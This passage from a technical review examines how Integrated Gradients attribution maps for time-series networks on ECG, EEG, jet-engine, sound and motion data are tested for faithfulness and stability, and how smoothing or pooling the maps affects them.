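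Deletion can also seem to work well for one class and badly for another, as *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports, and averaging over all recordings hides the difference. One possible cause is how the network classifies an empty signal. If it classifies a flat line as healthy, deleting parts of a healthy recording may never lower the score for "healthy", however good the map is.

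### When opposite effects cancel

When a map has both positive and negative values, a deletion test also needs a rule for ranking them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two established scores for time series. One ranks time points by absolute attribution, and the other ignores every attribution that is zero or negative.

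*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), which also proposes a variant of IG, showed that ranking points by absolute value can make a good map look bad. The usual test removes the $K$ highest-ranked points all at once and measures how much the output changes. Suppose four readings change a patient's predicted risk of death by +20, −20, +5 and +5 percentage points, and these effects add up. A correct map ranks the first two highest, but removing both leaves the risk unchanged. If a poor map ranks the last two highest, removing them changes the risk by 10 points, so the poor map scores better.

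The test therefore rewards maps that select points with effects in the same direction. To prevent this, Jang and colleagues remove the points one at a time and add up the size of every change. Let $x_k^{\uparrow}$ be the input after removal of the $k$ points with the largest absolute attributions, and let $F$ be the list of class probabilities. The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1 ,$$

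where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. Higher is better. In the example there are two classes, death and survival, so each change counts twice. The correct map scores 2 × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.8 and the poor one 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2.

Its counterpart, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), uses the same sum but removes the points with the smallest absolute attributions first. A lower score is better, because removing unimportant points should not change the prediction. Maps that give no weight to points with negative effects score poorly, because CPP removes those points early and the prediction changes.

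Jang and colleagues tested both kinds of score on a network that predicts deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data with 32 measurements. They compared IG with Extrmask, which learns a mask over the input. The older test counts how many predictions stay the same when the top 10% of points are removed, so a lower value is better.

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD for 50 points (higher is better) |
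|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| IG, by absolute value | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| IG, by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |

Extrmask scores better than IG ranked by absolute value on the older test, but worse on CPD. Comparing the two IG rows is even more informative because they use the same maps. When points are ranked by signed value instead, the ones removed mostly push the output in one direction. This moves IG from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it on the older test, but lowers its CPD because the ranking now skips points with large negative effects.

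Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between removing positive and negative points can inflate CPD. When the output is a probability, removing many positive points in a row pushes it close to zero, where further removals barely change it. Alternating keeps the probability in a range where it can still move. The ranking should therefore use only the absolute size of each attribution.

CPD can also reward the large opposite weights on neighbouring samples described in the previous section. For $11x_1 - 9x_2$ at (1, 1), removing $x_1$ takes the output from 2 to −9, and then removing $x_2$ takes it to 0. CPD adds the sizes of these changes, 11 and 9, to get 20, although removing both samples changes the output by only 2. Whether 20 is a better measure than 2 depends on whether the two readings could ever differ in a real recording as much as they do when only $x_1$ is removed.

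The replacement value also matters. On the hospital data, with 10% of points removed, IG scored 0.549 when zeros replaced them and 0.243 when averages did. GradientSHAP scored slightly lower than IG with zeros (0.522) and slightly higher with averages (0.250), but both differences were within the margin of error.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the weight randomisation test that revealed a weakness of SmoothGrad on ECGs. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, usually starting from the output, and another randomises one layer at a time.

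*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows why methods shouldn't be ranked by how much their maps change under randomization. A map of pure random noise gets an almost perfect score, because two such maps have nothing in common, so the test favors noisy gradients. In the paper's image experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than IG on this test but clearly better when parts of the image were covered. A smoothed map may likewise score worse than the original for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

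Some similarity between the maps can also be correct while part of the network is still intact. If the early layers ignore a feature, it should get zero attribution whatever the later layers do. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may barely affect the output, and then the map should barely change either, so it helps to measure how much the output changes at every step. In the ECG study, map correlations and classification performance fell at about the same rate.

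Binder and colleagues report that IG failed the original test, which used absolute values, but passed once other researchers kept the signs of the attributions. With a zero baseline, IG multiplies the gradients of both the trained and the random network by the same signal, so the absolute values of both maps tend to be large where the signal is large. The signed maps lack this resemblance because the random network's gradients have random signs.

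Weight randomisation works best as a pass-or-fail test on signed maps, with the whole network randomised. The map passes if randomisation lowers its correlation with the original map to about the level seen with maps from other recordings. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses this test only as a complement to others.

### Comparison with known event times

If we know when the decisive event occurs, we can check whether the map points to it. This is easiest with artificial signals, where the researcher inserts the event. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for such tests, includes several scores:

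- The *pointing game* checks whether the highest attribution falls inside the event.
- *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of all attribution inside the event.
- *Relevance rank accuracy* checks how many of the top-ranked time points fall inside it.
- The *area under the precision-recall curve* measures how well the attributions separate event points from the rest at every possible cut-off.

A random map also gets some of these points right. If the event fills 20% of the signal, a random map's area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.2. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the event's share $p$ from the area and divides by $1 - p$, so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one 1. The ultrasound study found that a calculated chance level can be wrong and recommends measuring it with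 random maps. For IG on an ECG, I would suggest random gradients multiplied by the signal as a stricter control, because tall waves get large attributions even without a trained network.

Without it, a large share of attribution in the tallest wave is hard to interpret. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports such a share, 61.4%.

Scoring a map by its overlap with a known event tests whether it matches the researcher's knowledge of the signal, without checking what the model uses. The network may solve the task using only part of the event. For example, if the signal level jumps up and drops back 60 samples later, the network may respond only to those two changes. A map that highlights just the changes is then correct but scores badly.

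Baer and colleagues measured how often scoring maps against known events agrees with scoring them by deletion. They generated noise signals of 150 time points with one inserted event, whose height or length was the only difference between the two classes. They computed plain gradients, IG and occlusion maps for two types of network. The maps scored better for the class with the larger or longer event in seven of eight datasets when judged by the known events, but better for the other class in six of eight when judged by deletion. The rank correlation between the two scores for individual signals averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

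Smoothing affects this test by moving attribution across the edges of an event. If all the attribution is on the event's last sample, a centred five-point average moves 40% of it outside. The loss is small for long events but can be serious for a short spike.

### Why a constant map scores so well

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Index that converts the average change in a map, $\Delta$, into a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$. Different versions cover input noise, retraining and other changes. The temporal version compares the maps of consecutive time steps.

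They also tested a constant explainer, which returns the same map for every input, so $\Delta = 0$ and its temporal reliability is a perfect 1.0. But when they used each explainer's top-ranked features for prediction, the constant explainer had an $R^2$ of −0.0002, explaining none of the variation. Gradient times input had a temporal reliability of only 0.21 but an $R^2$ of 0.87.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explainer proves that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is doubtful, at least for temporal reliability, since gradient times input was useful despite its low score. The index can also depend on the scale of the maps. If the distance it uses grows in proportion to the attributions, dividing them all by 100 would raise a score of 0.21 to 0.96.

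Dynamask, a method that pushes each attribution towards 0 or 1, is a less extreme case from practice. Its attributions did not change at all under slight noise on any of the six datasets that Mercier and colleagues used. Yet on four of them, restoring 90% of the network's original predictions took more data with Dynamask's ranking than with IG's. On recordings of handwritten characters, it took 55% of the points with Dynamask and 12% with IG.

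The more an attribution map is smoothed, the closer it gets to a constant. If a moving average is as wide as the whole recording, every time point gets the same attribution. The resulting map satisfies completeness because its total is still correct, and its jaggedness is zero, but it contains no information about when something happened.

### Tests to run before and after smoothing

A smoothed map should come with at least the following tests, run on both the original and smoothed maps with the same recordings, noise and replacement values.

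| Test | What to report | Reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Jaggedness | $J$ and the number of sign changes | The original map |
| Input stability | Average rank correlation over noisy copies, and the change in output | Maps of other recordings, smoothed in the same way |
| Seed agreement | Average correlation over pairs of retrained networks | Maps of other recordings, smoothed in the same way |
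| Deletion | CPD and CPP for single samples and for fixed blocks, with two replacement values | Random order, and the map of another recording |
| Weight randomisation | Pass or fail, on signed maps | Maps of other recordings, smoothed in the same way |

Seed agreement takes the most compute of these tests. Someone who only wants to explain one network's decisions can skip it, but it is essential for anyone using the map to learn about the disease or the machine. Known event times are a valuable addition where they exist.

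Lower jaggedness and higher stability count in favor of smoothing only if the deletion scores do not fall. If CPD falls for single samples but not for blocks, smoothing has removed only detail finer than a block, which may not matter to a cardiologist looking for the right wave. If CPD falls for blocks too, the smoothed map no longer correctly identifies the longer stretches that the model uses, and the original map is more reliable despite its noise.

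## What the tests found on heart, brain, machine and motion signals

Few researchers have run these tests on signal networks. Their results suggest that slight input noise barely changes an IG map, at least in small networks, while retraining changes it considerably. Evidence on whether the maps highlight the right moments is scarcer and more mixed.

### Heartbeats

Arends and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, using 873,710 ECGs that the University Medical Center Utrecht recorded from 192,257 patients between 1997 and 2020. Each ECG lasted ten seconds, but the networks received only its median beat, a single noise-reduced heartbeat that the recording software computes from all ten seconds. Almost all the ECGs went into training. The test set had 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. Twelve methods applied to 90 networks produced about 1.5 million maps from these ECGs.

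The 90 networks were ten retrained copies for each of nine diagnoses. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random recording with the diagnosis higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The copies' maps agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. SmoothGrad on the plain gradient had the highest average, 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, 0.29. Arends and colleagues give 0.52 as the overall average, but their averages for individual diagnoses run from 0.54 to 0.62, so the true figure is probably slightly higher. They expected only a few parts of the beat to matter for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, but the average there was still only 0.57.

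None of the experiments measured how strongly the maps of different patients correlate, so the agreement on what is specific to a recording may be even lower. The filter mentioned in the previous section may also have raised these numbers, although Arends and colleagues describe it only for the comparison between methods, not the one across seeds.

One of the twelve methods was IG combined with SmoothGrad, which should help show whether averaging over noisy copies makes retrained networks agree. Only SmoothGrad on the plain gradient and Guided Grad-CAM were extremes, so IG probably lies between 0.41 and 0.65 both with and without the averaging. If so, the averaging did not bring IG close to 0.82.

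SmoothGrad may have scored so much higher on the plain gradient because of a default setting in Captum, the software library that Arends and colleagues used, which discards the plain gradient's sign. If they kept the default, the maps of two networks could correlate just because both have large values around the same part of the heartbeat, even where the gradients have opposite signs.

The weight randomisation test also suggests that the averaging is not the main reason. After randomisation, SmoothGrad maps kept some of their correlation with the originals, but so did plain gradient maps, which use no averaging. IG with SmoothGrad was among the methods that lost nearly all of their correlation. The test used only one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, so it is worth repeating for the other diagnoses.

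SmoothGrad on the plain gradient also did best in the deletion test. When Arends and colleagues replaced the 30% of each heartbeat that it ranked highest, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The AUROC fell to about 0.65 for the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT. It fell to about 0.75 for most other methods, apparently including both versions of IG, and was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM's ranking.

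This version of the deletion test probably favors gradients. Where the signal is smooth, interpolating between neighbouring samples changes it very little, so much of the disturbance comes from the random noise that Arends and colleagues added to the new values. The gradient at the input describes how the network responds to small disturbances, whereas IG divides up the whole change in output from the baseline. SmoothGrad may therefore have found the samples where noise does the most damage, which are not necessarily the ones that account for the prediction. A comparison with samples replaced in random order would have shown how much damage the noise does by itself.

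Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are exploratory tools and are not reliable enough for critical uses in healthcare. They also point out that, even with better agreement, a map that highlights the T wave (the gentle wave after the heartbeat's tall spike) would not show whether the network is responding to the wave's height, shape or timing. Altering each of these separately and rerunning the network would tell them apart.

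### Jet engines

The ECG study did not test input stability. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured both input stability and seed agreement, on networks that predict a jet engine's remaining useful life (RUL), the number of flights, or cycles, left before it fails. The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of engines wearing out, and each input covers the last 30 cycles of sensor readings.

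They compared three kinds of map:

- IG, with a zero baseline and 24 steps.
- Occlusion, which sets three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero and records how far the prediction drops.
- Attention, the weights that a Transformer network gives to different time steps when it combines them.

The first two explained an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, and the third explained a Transformer. The table shows the results for 40 test engines.

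| Test | IG | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% of readings, in cycles (higher is better) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Distance from the original prediction with only the top 20% inserted, in cycles (lower is better) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Rank correlation under input noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation across two seeds | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not measured |

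The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where each sensor's readings have a standard deviation of about 1. Nguyen and colleagues chose this level by convention, without measuring the noise of real sensors. The high stability is less surprising for this network than for a deep ReLU network, because an LSTM normally uses smooth functions and this one had only two layers, so its gradient should change gradually with the input. The result may not carry over to a network like the ECG study's, which has 22 convolutional layers and uses ReLU.

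The seed agreement of 0.63 is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a single pair of networks and compares absolute attributions. These can look alike just because IG multiplies both networks' gradients by the same readings, as in the weight randomisation test. Suppose the readings and the two networks' average gradients are all independent and normally distributed. The two networks' absolute attributions are then products that share one of their two factors, so their logarithms have a correlation of exactly 0.5. Taking logarithms doesn't change ranks, so the rank correlation is also close to 0.5, even though the networks' gradients are unrelated. To judge 0.63, we would need to know how well the map from a trained network agrees with one from an untrained network.

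The gap between IG and attention, 36 cycles against 13, is large, but it is partly due to the setup of the comparison, which used a different network for each method. The attention map also gives every sensor the same value at a given time, so deleting its top 20% deletes all sensors in six of the 30 cycles, while IG can select the most important sensor in each cycle. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably conclude that attention should not be used to identify a faulty sensor, and they recommend IG or occlusion instead.

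They then trained one LSTM on each of two harder datasets, with engines operating under six different conditions, and tested 20 engines from each. Deleting the top 20% moved the prediction by 61 cycles for occlusion and 42 for IG on one dataset, and by 52 and 35 on the other. The two methods had been practically tied under a single condition, although the paper describes the ranking as the same.

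One explanation is that occlusion is nearly the same as the deletion test, since both set readings to zero and measure how the prediction changes. Zero is the average over all six conditions and may not be a normal reading under any of them. The network can then react strongly to a reading of zero, and occlusion measures this reaction directly. IG moves all the readings towards zero together, so it never measures the effect of a single zero among otherwise normal readings. A fairer test would replace deleted readings with their average for the engine's current condition.

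### Brain activity, movement and electricity load

Sengupta and colleagues applied their Explanation Reliability Index to IG on EEG, motion-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, and hourly electricity load in five Norwegian regions. The paper labels the results inconsistently. The main table presents its values as drift, the average change in the map, so a larger value should mean a less reliable map. For EEG with input noise, the table gives 0.997, which as drift would make the reliability 1/(1 + 0.997), or about 0.50. But the appendix gives the same 0.997 as the reliability.

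The appendix is probably right, because one SHAP value in the table is −0.29, and neither an average distance nor a score of the form 1/(1 + drift) can be negative. The appendix also describes the score for model changes as a cosine similarity, which can be negative when two maps point in opposite directions. The IG results below assume that the appendix is right.

| Change | EEG | Activity recognition | Electricity load |
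|---|---|---|---|
| Slight input noise | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Further training of the same network | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

As with the jet engines, noise hardly affected the maps, but changes to the network affected them much more on two of the three datasets. These networks were also small, with two layers each. The second row compares maps from successive checkpoints of one network, saved during training, so it does not measure agreement between networks trained from different seeds. It also includes early checkpoints, when the network had not yet learned much.

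The 0.32 for activity recognition is especially hard to interpret, because random attributions scored higher in the table, at 0.43. DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a baseline, scored 0.78 on the same networks. IG's lower score could mean that its maps changed a great deal during training, but the random score suggests that the measure may be flawed.

The scores for consecutive time steps are even more confusing, because the table seems to report drift for some datasets and reliability for others. For EEG, the table gives IG a value of 0.024 and the text gives a temporal reliability of 0.977. Since 1/(1 + 0.024) is 0.977, the table's value is drift. For electricity load, the table gives 0.949, which the appendix treats as reliability. The value for activity recognition is 0.003, which would mean that the maps were almost perfectly steady from one time step to the next if it is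 drift, or hardly related if it is reliability. The appendix describes temporal smoothness on this dataset as a weakness, which fits reliability.

The EEG results may not apply to real brains, because the appendix mentions a sequence of brain states "used for simulation". On real EEGs, Šarčević and Frid found attributions over time comparatively unstable.

### Does seed disagreement break an axiom?

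Arends and colleagues relate the disagreement between retrained networks to IG's axiom of implementation invariance. They write that functionally equivalent models should yield similar attributions, and then note that their models all performed well but had quite different maps. This does not show that IG violates the axiom, because the axiom covers only models that compute the same function, and equally accurate models can compute different ones.

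Two networks with the same AUROC can still compute different functions, because the AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the recordings. If we square every probability that a network produces, the function and its attributions change, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Two networks can also reach the same AUROC by making mistakes on different patients.

Two models can even give the same output for every real recording and still have different maps. Suppose two neighbouring readings are always equal, and compare

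$$f = x_1 + x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g = 2x_1 .$$

On any real recording, both models output twice the reading, so no test on real data can distinguish them. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), IG gives (1, 1) for $f$ and (2, 0) for $g$. Both maps are correct, because $g$ ignores $x_2$. The outputs would differ only if the two readings differed, as at (1, 0), where $f$ gives 1 and $g$ gives 2.

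Testing implementation invariance requires two networks that compute exactly the same function, which retraining from another seed generally doesn't produce. For example, we can take a trained ReLU network, multiply one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10. This leaves every output and every gradient with respect to the input unchanged, so the IG maps are identical apart from rounding errors.

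Arends and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that training can end in different but equally valid internal representations. But different representations alone would not change an IG map, as the rescaled network shows. The networks' functions must differ too, either on real recordings or on the altered ones that the gradients and the path involve.

If one ECG network needs the P wave, the small wave before the spike, and another does not, their maps should disagree, and a cardiologist would want to know. But if the networks differ only in how they divide weight between neighbouring samples, as $f$ and $g$ do, the disagreement has little medical meaning.

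A simple experiment could distinguish these cases by flattening the P wave in the same recordings and comparing how much each network's output changes. If the outputs change by similar amounts but the maps disagree about the P wave, the disagreement probably concerns details that seldom matter in real recordings. If the outputs change by different amounts, the networks depend on different parts of the heartbeat. Neither the ECG study nor the jet-engine study included this experiment.

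Seed disagreement is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about a disease from a map, since the next network might highlight something else. One remedy is to average the outputs of several networks and explain the average. By linearity, its IG map is the average of their maps. Suppose the maps of any two networks have a correlation of $r$ and the same variance. Then the average maps of two separate groups of $n$ networks have a correlation of

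$$\frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/n} .$$

With $r = 0.5$ and ten networks in each group, this is 0.91. So the average map is much more reproducible, but it describes the group and not any single network. A feature that only two of the ten networks use would almost disappear from it.

### Household sounds with known times

A map can be reproducible and still highlight the wrong moments. Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, tested this by mixing sounds such as speech, barking and running water into ten-second clips, so they knew when each sound occurred. They trained a network to recognise which of ten kinds of sound a clip contains, without telling it when the sounds occurred. They computed IG maps with 50 steps and silence as the baseline, and checked whether the attribution fell on the right part of each clip.

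For comparison, they trained two detectors that give a separate score for each moment. One learned only from labels for whole clips, as did the network that IG explained, and the other also learned from the true event times. The overlap in the table is the time that both the method and the true labels mark as part of the event, divided by the time that at least one of them marks.

| Method | Overlap with true times | Peak inside the event |
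|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Detector trained on clip labels | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Detector trained on true times | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| Random values | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% |

IG did much better than random values, so the classifier evidently retained information about when the sounds occurred. Its overlap was also close to that of the trained detectors. But its highest attribution fell outside the event in about one case in six, compared with one in 37 for the detector trained on clip labels. Relying only on the strongest peak of an IG map will therefore mislead more often than the similar overlap suggests.

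The gap in overlap is narrow partly because of the cut-off that decides which moments count as highlighted, and the detectors have a clear lead when each method uses a cut-off that suits it. IG reached its best overlap, 0.39, with a cut-off at the 56th percentile. In a separate comparison of cut-offs, the best overlap was 0.54 for the detector trained on clip labels and 0.65 for the one trained on true times.

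IG looks better if every kind of sound counts equally, with the ten results averaging 0.46 for IG and 0.47 for the detector trained on clip labels. IG was ahead on barking (0.45 against 0.32) and behind on speech (0.32 against 0.41). Some of these results rest on very few of the 97 test clips, because Dumpis and Virtanen computed maps only for sounds that the classifier had recognised. It recognised only 15% of the blenders, for example.

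IG did best on continuous sounds, with an overlap of 0.67 for electric shavers, and worst on the clatter of dishes, with 0.20. The cut-off may explain part of this difference. If the 56th-percentile cut-off applies to each map separately, it always marks 44% of the clip, or 4.4 seconds. The overlap for a one-second sound is then at most 1/4.4, or about 0.23, even if the map is perfect.

Low overlap can also mean that the network uses only part of an event. This classifier keeps only the maximum of each internal feature over the clip, so it may recognise speech from a few distinctive moments.

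Loudness is an important control because IG multiplies by the waveform, which favors loud moments. Surprisingly, loudness found the event less often than random values did. The events were 15 to 25 decibels above the background noise, so the loudest moment of a clip should usually fall inside one of them. This control may therefore contain an error, which makes its very low score weak evidence that the IG maps don't simply follow loudness. Maps from an untrained copy of the classifier would be a better control.

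Dumpis and Virtanen also averaged the absolute attributions over 100-millisecond windows before scoring them. Each clip has 320,000 samples, and each window combines 3,200 attributions. Their results show that IG can locate events at this coarse scale, but not whether individual attributions are meaningful or how jagged the original maps were.

### The claim that IG is smooth on motion data

*Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that explain how networks recognise activities from sensors, claims that IG yields "smooth, temporally consistent attributions" on sensor data. This is surprising given the findings above. The review gives no measurements of its own and cites a single study for the claim, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020).

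That study does not support the claim. Ismail and colleagues generated artificial time series in which they knew which features carried information and when, and tested several attribution methods, including IG, on several types of network. The methods generally failed to identify the important features over time. In their view, this was mainly because the maps did not separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a feature at that step. They got better maps by scoring the time steps first and then the features within each one.

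Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) later reached a similar conclusion using real data. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, they examined gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on five datasets and found that all the methods lacked consistency and robustness to some extent.

Kundu and colleagues also qualify their claim. They list sensitivity to gradients and baselines as a limitation of the family of methods that includes IG, and they count among the field's open problems that many explanations do not adequately capture continuity over time. Their one detailed example of IG is XTinyHAR, a small Transformer for motion sensors, whose maps highlight the periods with the most movement. If the baseline is zero, multiplying by the signal could by itself produce much of that pattern.

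The claim may be true in the sense that IG maps can be less erratic than maps of the gradient at a single point, which is the comparison Kundu and colleagues draw. But IG averages over scaled copies of the whole recording, not over neighbouring time points, so nothing in the method makes one attribution similar to the next. None of these studies reports $J$, the relative jaggedness defined in the previous section, for unfiltered maps of motion data, which would settle the question.

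## Filtering or pooling the finished map

IG does not make neighbouring attributions similar, so the remedy that takes the least computation is to smooth the finished map. This needs no further runs of the network, and it works on maps that someone else has computed. But a filter uses only the map, so it removes real irregularities along with accidental ones.

### Moving averages and other filters

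A moving average replaces each attribution with the mean of the attributions in a window around it. A Gaussian filter also averages, but gives nearby points more weight than distant ones. A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a polynomial, often a cubic, to the points in a window and takes the fitted value at the centre. This is also a weighted sum with fixed weights. The table shows how each filter changes a map with a single spike, (0, 0, 6, 0, 0).

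| Filter | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point moving average | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (0, 2, 2, 2, 0) |
| Three-point approximation of a Gaussian | ¼, ½, ¼ | (0, 1.5, 3, 1.5, 0) |
| Five-point Savitzky–Golay, cubic | −3, 12, 17, 12, −3, all divided by 35 | (−0.5, 2.1, 2.9, 2.1, −0.5) |

*A Generic Transferable EEG Decoder for Online Detection of Error Potential* points out that moving averages flatten and widen peaks. *Fully Online Multicommand Brain-Computer Interface with Visual Neurofeedback Using SSVEP Paradigm* uses a Savitzky–Golay filter on the power of brain signals because it better preserves the maxima and width of peaks. But this filter removes less noise. If the noise is independent from one time point to the next, a 31-point moving average reduces its standard deviation to 18% of the original, while a cubic Savitzky–Golay filter of the same width reduces it only to 27%. The Savitzky–Golay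 filter can also give small negative attributions to points whose attribution was zero.

The filter's width should be set in milliseconds, based on the signal's time scale. Arends and colleagues used a 31-sample cubic Savitzky–Golay filter, which spans 62 ms at 500 samples per second. At 128 samples per second, a common rate for EEGs, the same filter would span 242 ms. The tall spike of a heartbeat lasts roughly 100 ms, so a 62 ms filter can separate it from the wave that follows, but it blurs the spike's rise into its fall. For a rhythm, the natural width is one full cycle.

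The filter should run along the time axis only. Neighbouring rows of the grid do not always come from neighbouring electrodes, so a two-dimensional image filter would mix unrelated channels.

### Which axioms survive

A filter turns the map $A$ into

$$\tilde A_i = \sum_j g_{ij} A_j ,$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the share of attribution $j$ that goes to point $i$. Because the weights are fixed and the filter uses nothing but the map, linearity and implementation invariance survive. The sensitivity axiom also survives if each point keeps a non-zero share of its own attribution.

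Let $g_{ij}$ be the share of attribution $j$ that the filter moves to point $i$. Completeness holds for every map if the shares of each attribution add up to 1, so that $\sum_i g_{ij} = 1$ for every $j$. A three-point average meets this condition in the middle of the recording, where it turns a spike of 6 into three values of 2. At the edge, the result depends on which values the software uses beyond the end of the recording. With zeros, (6, 0, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0), which loses a third of the attribution. Averaging only the points that exist gives (3, 2, 0), which adds up to 5 instead of 6. Mirroring the map at its edge, with the last value repeated, gives (4, 2, 0) and keeps the total for any symmetric filter.

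The map no longer satisfies the dummy property. In (0, 2, 2, 2, 0), two readings that the model may ignore now have a third of the attribution each. Symmetry fails too. Suppose the model treats three readings interchangeably and each has an attribution of 6, but two are neighbours and the third stands alone. After three-point averaging, the neighbours have 4 each and the third has 2.

*TimeREISE*, which proposes an attribution method for time series, defends giving credit to the neighbours of a peak, because changing them changes the peak. This is sometimes right. Take a peak detector that subtracts the average of the two neighbours from the middle reading,

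$$f = x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_3),$$

and the input (0, 6, 0). With a zero baseline, IG gives (0, 6, 0), although raising either neighbour to 6 would lower the output by 3. A three-point average spreads the attribution to (2, 2, 2). This map does show that the neighbours matter, but it has the sign wrong, since raising them lowers the output. If the model really ignores the neighbours, the argument fails altogether.

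### Sums over windows

A safer option is to divide the recording into non-overlapping windows and add up the attributions in each. With windows of three samples, (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0) becomes (6, 0). The total is unchanged, and a window that the model ignores still gets zero. The pooled map is just coarser, showing only that the reading that mattered is somewhere in the first three samples.

The position of the window boundaries can affect the result, because a window that ends in the middle of a wave splits the wave's attribution between two sums. One can place the boundaries at meaningful points, such as the start and end of each wave in a heartbeat, or repeat the sums with all boundaries shifted by half a window. If the windows differ in length, the attribution per millisecond is also worth reporting, since many small values can add up to a large sum in a long window.

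Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested sums of this kind on EEGs in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*. They set a random stretch of one channel to zero and recorded the change in the network's output. They repeated this 100 times and correlated the changes with the summed attributions of the stretches, which covered between a tenth and half of the recording's length. They did this for seven attribution methods, two networks and three datasets.

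For the four best methods, including IG, the correlations were between 0.8 and 1 on recordings of drowsy and alert drivers. They varied much more on recordings of people imagining movements, where they ranged from 0.6 to 1 for one network and from 0.2 to 0.8 for the other, for stretches of half the recording's length. So for some recordings, even the sum over a long stretch poorly predicted the effect of deleting it. Replacing readings with zeros suits IG with a zero baseline, so other replacement values might give lower correlations.

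Some studies pool much further. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* reduces each map to one value per time point and one value per channel. These values are easy to plot, but they don't show which channel mattered when. For example, in a map with two channels as rows and two time points as columns, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) if channel 1 matters first and channel 2 second. If the order is reversed, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). In both maps, every channel and every time point sums to 1.

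### Absolute values before or after pooling

Many researchers remove the signs of a map, and doing so before or after summing within windows can reverse the ranking of two windows. Suppose one window contains the attributions (5, −5, 5, −5) and another contains (1, 1, 1, 1). Summing first and then taking absolute values gives scores of 0 and 4, while taking absolute values first gives 20 and 4.

Summing the signed attributions in a window gives the window's net contribution and preserves completeness. Summing their absolute values measures how much attribution of either sign the window contains, but the total no longer equals the change in output. Both can be useful, but readers need to know which one a map shows.

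Taking absolute values also stops noise from averaging out. Suppose a time point has a true attribution of 0.5, and each of 100 recordings adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the signed values is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1, so the point stands out from a background of zero. If we take absolute values first, the background rises to 0.80 and the point to only 0.90, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors that is easy to miss.

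*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compared several ways of processing ECG attribution maps. For IG on ordinary 12-lead recordings, absolute values worked best, with a Dice score (a measure of overlap between two regions) of 0.47. On a three-dimensional reconstruction of the same kind of data, rescaled values worked best, at 0.56. The study reports each method with the processing that suited it best, which can inflate the scores if the same recordings are used both to choose the processing and to score the method.

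### The tests on images

The most thorough tests of filtered IG maps used photographs. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) applied a Gaussian filter to finished maps from the image networks VGG11 and ResNet18. They repeated the work on the deeper VGG19 and ResNet152 in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). The filter's standard deviation was always a quarter of its width.

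In one test, four photographs of different classes were arranged in a two-by-two grid, and a map was computed for the class of one of them. The score was the share of all positive attribution that fell on that photograph, so an even spread would score 25%. Unfiltered IG did poorly: positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Smoothing the map improved the score on both types of network, and wider filters worked better. On the VGG networks, with a filter 257 pixels wide, IG overtook Grad-CAM, which normally explains only the last layers.

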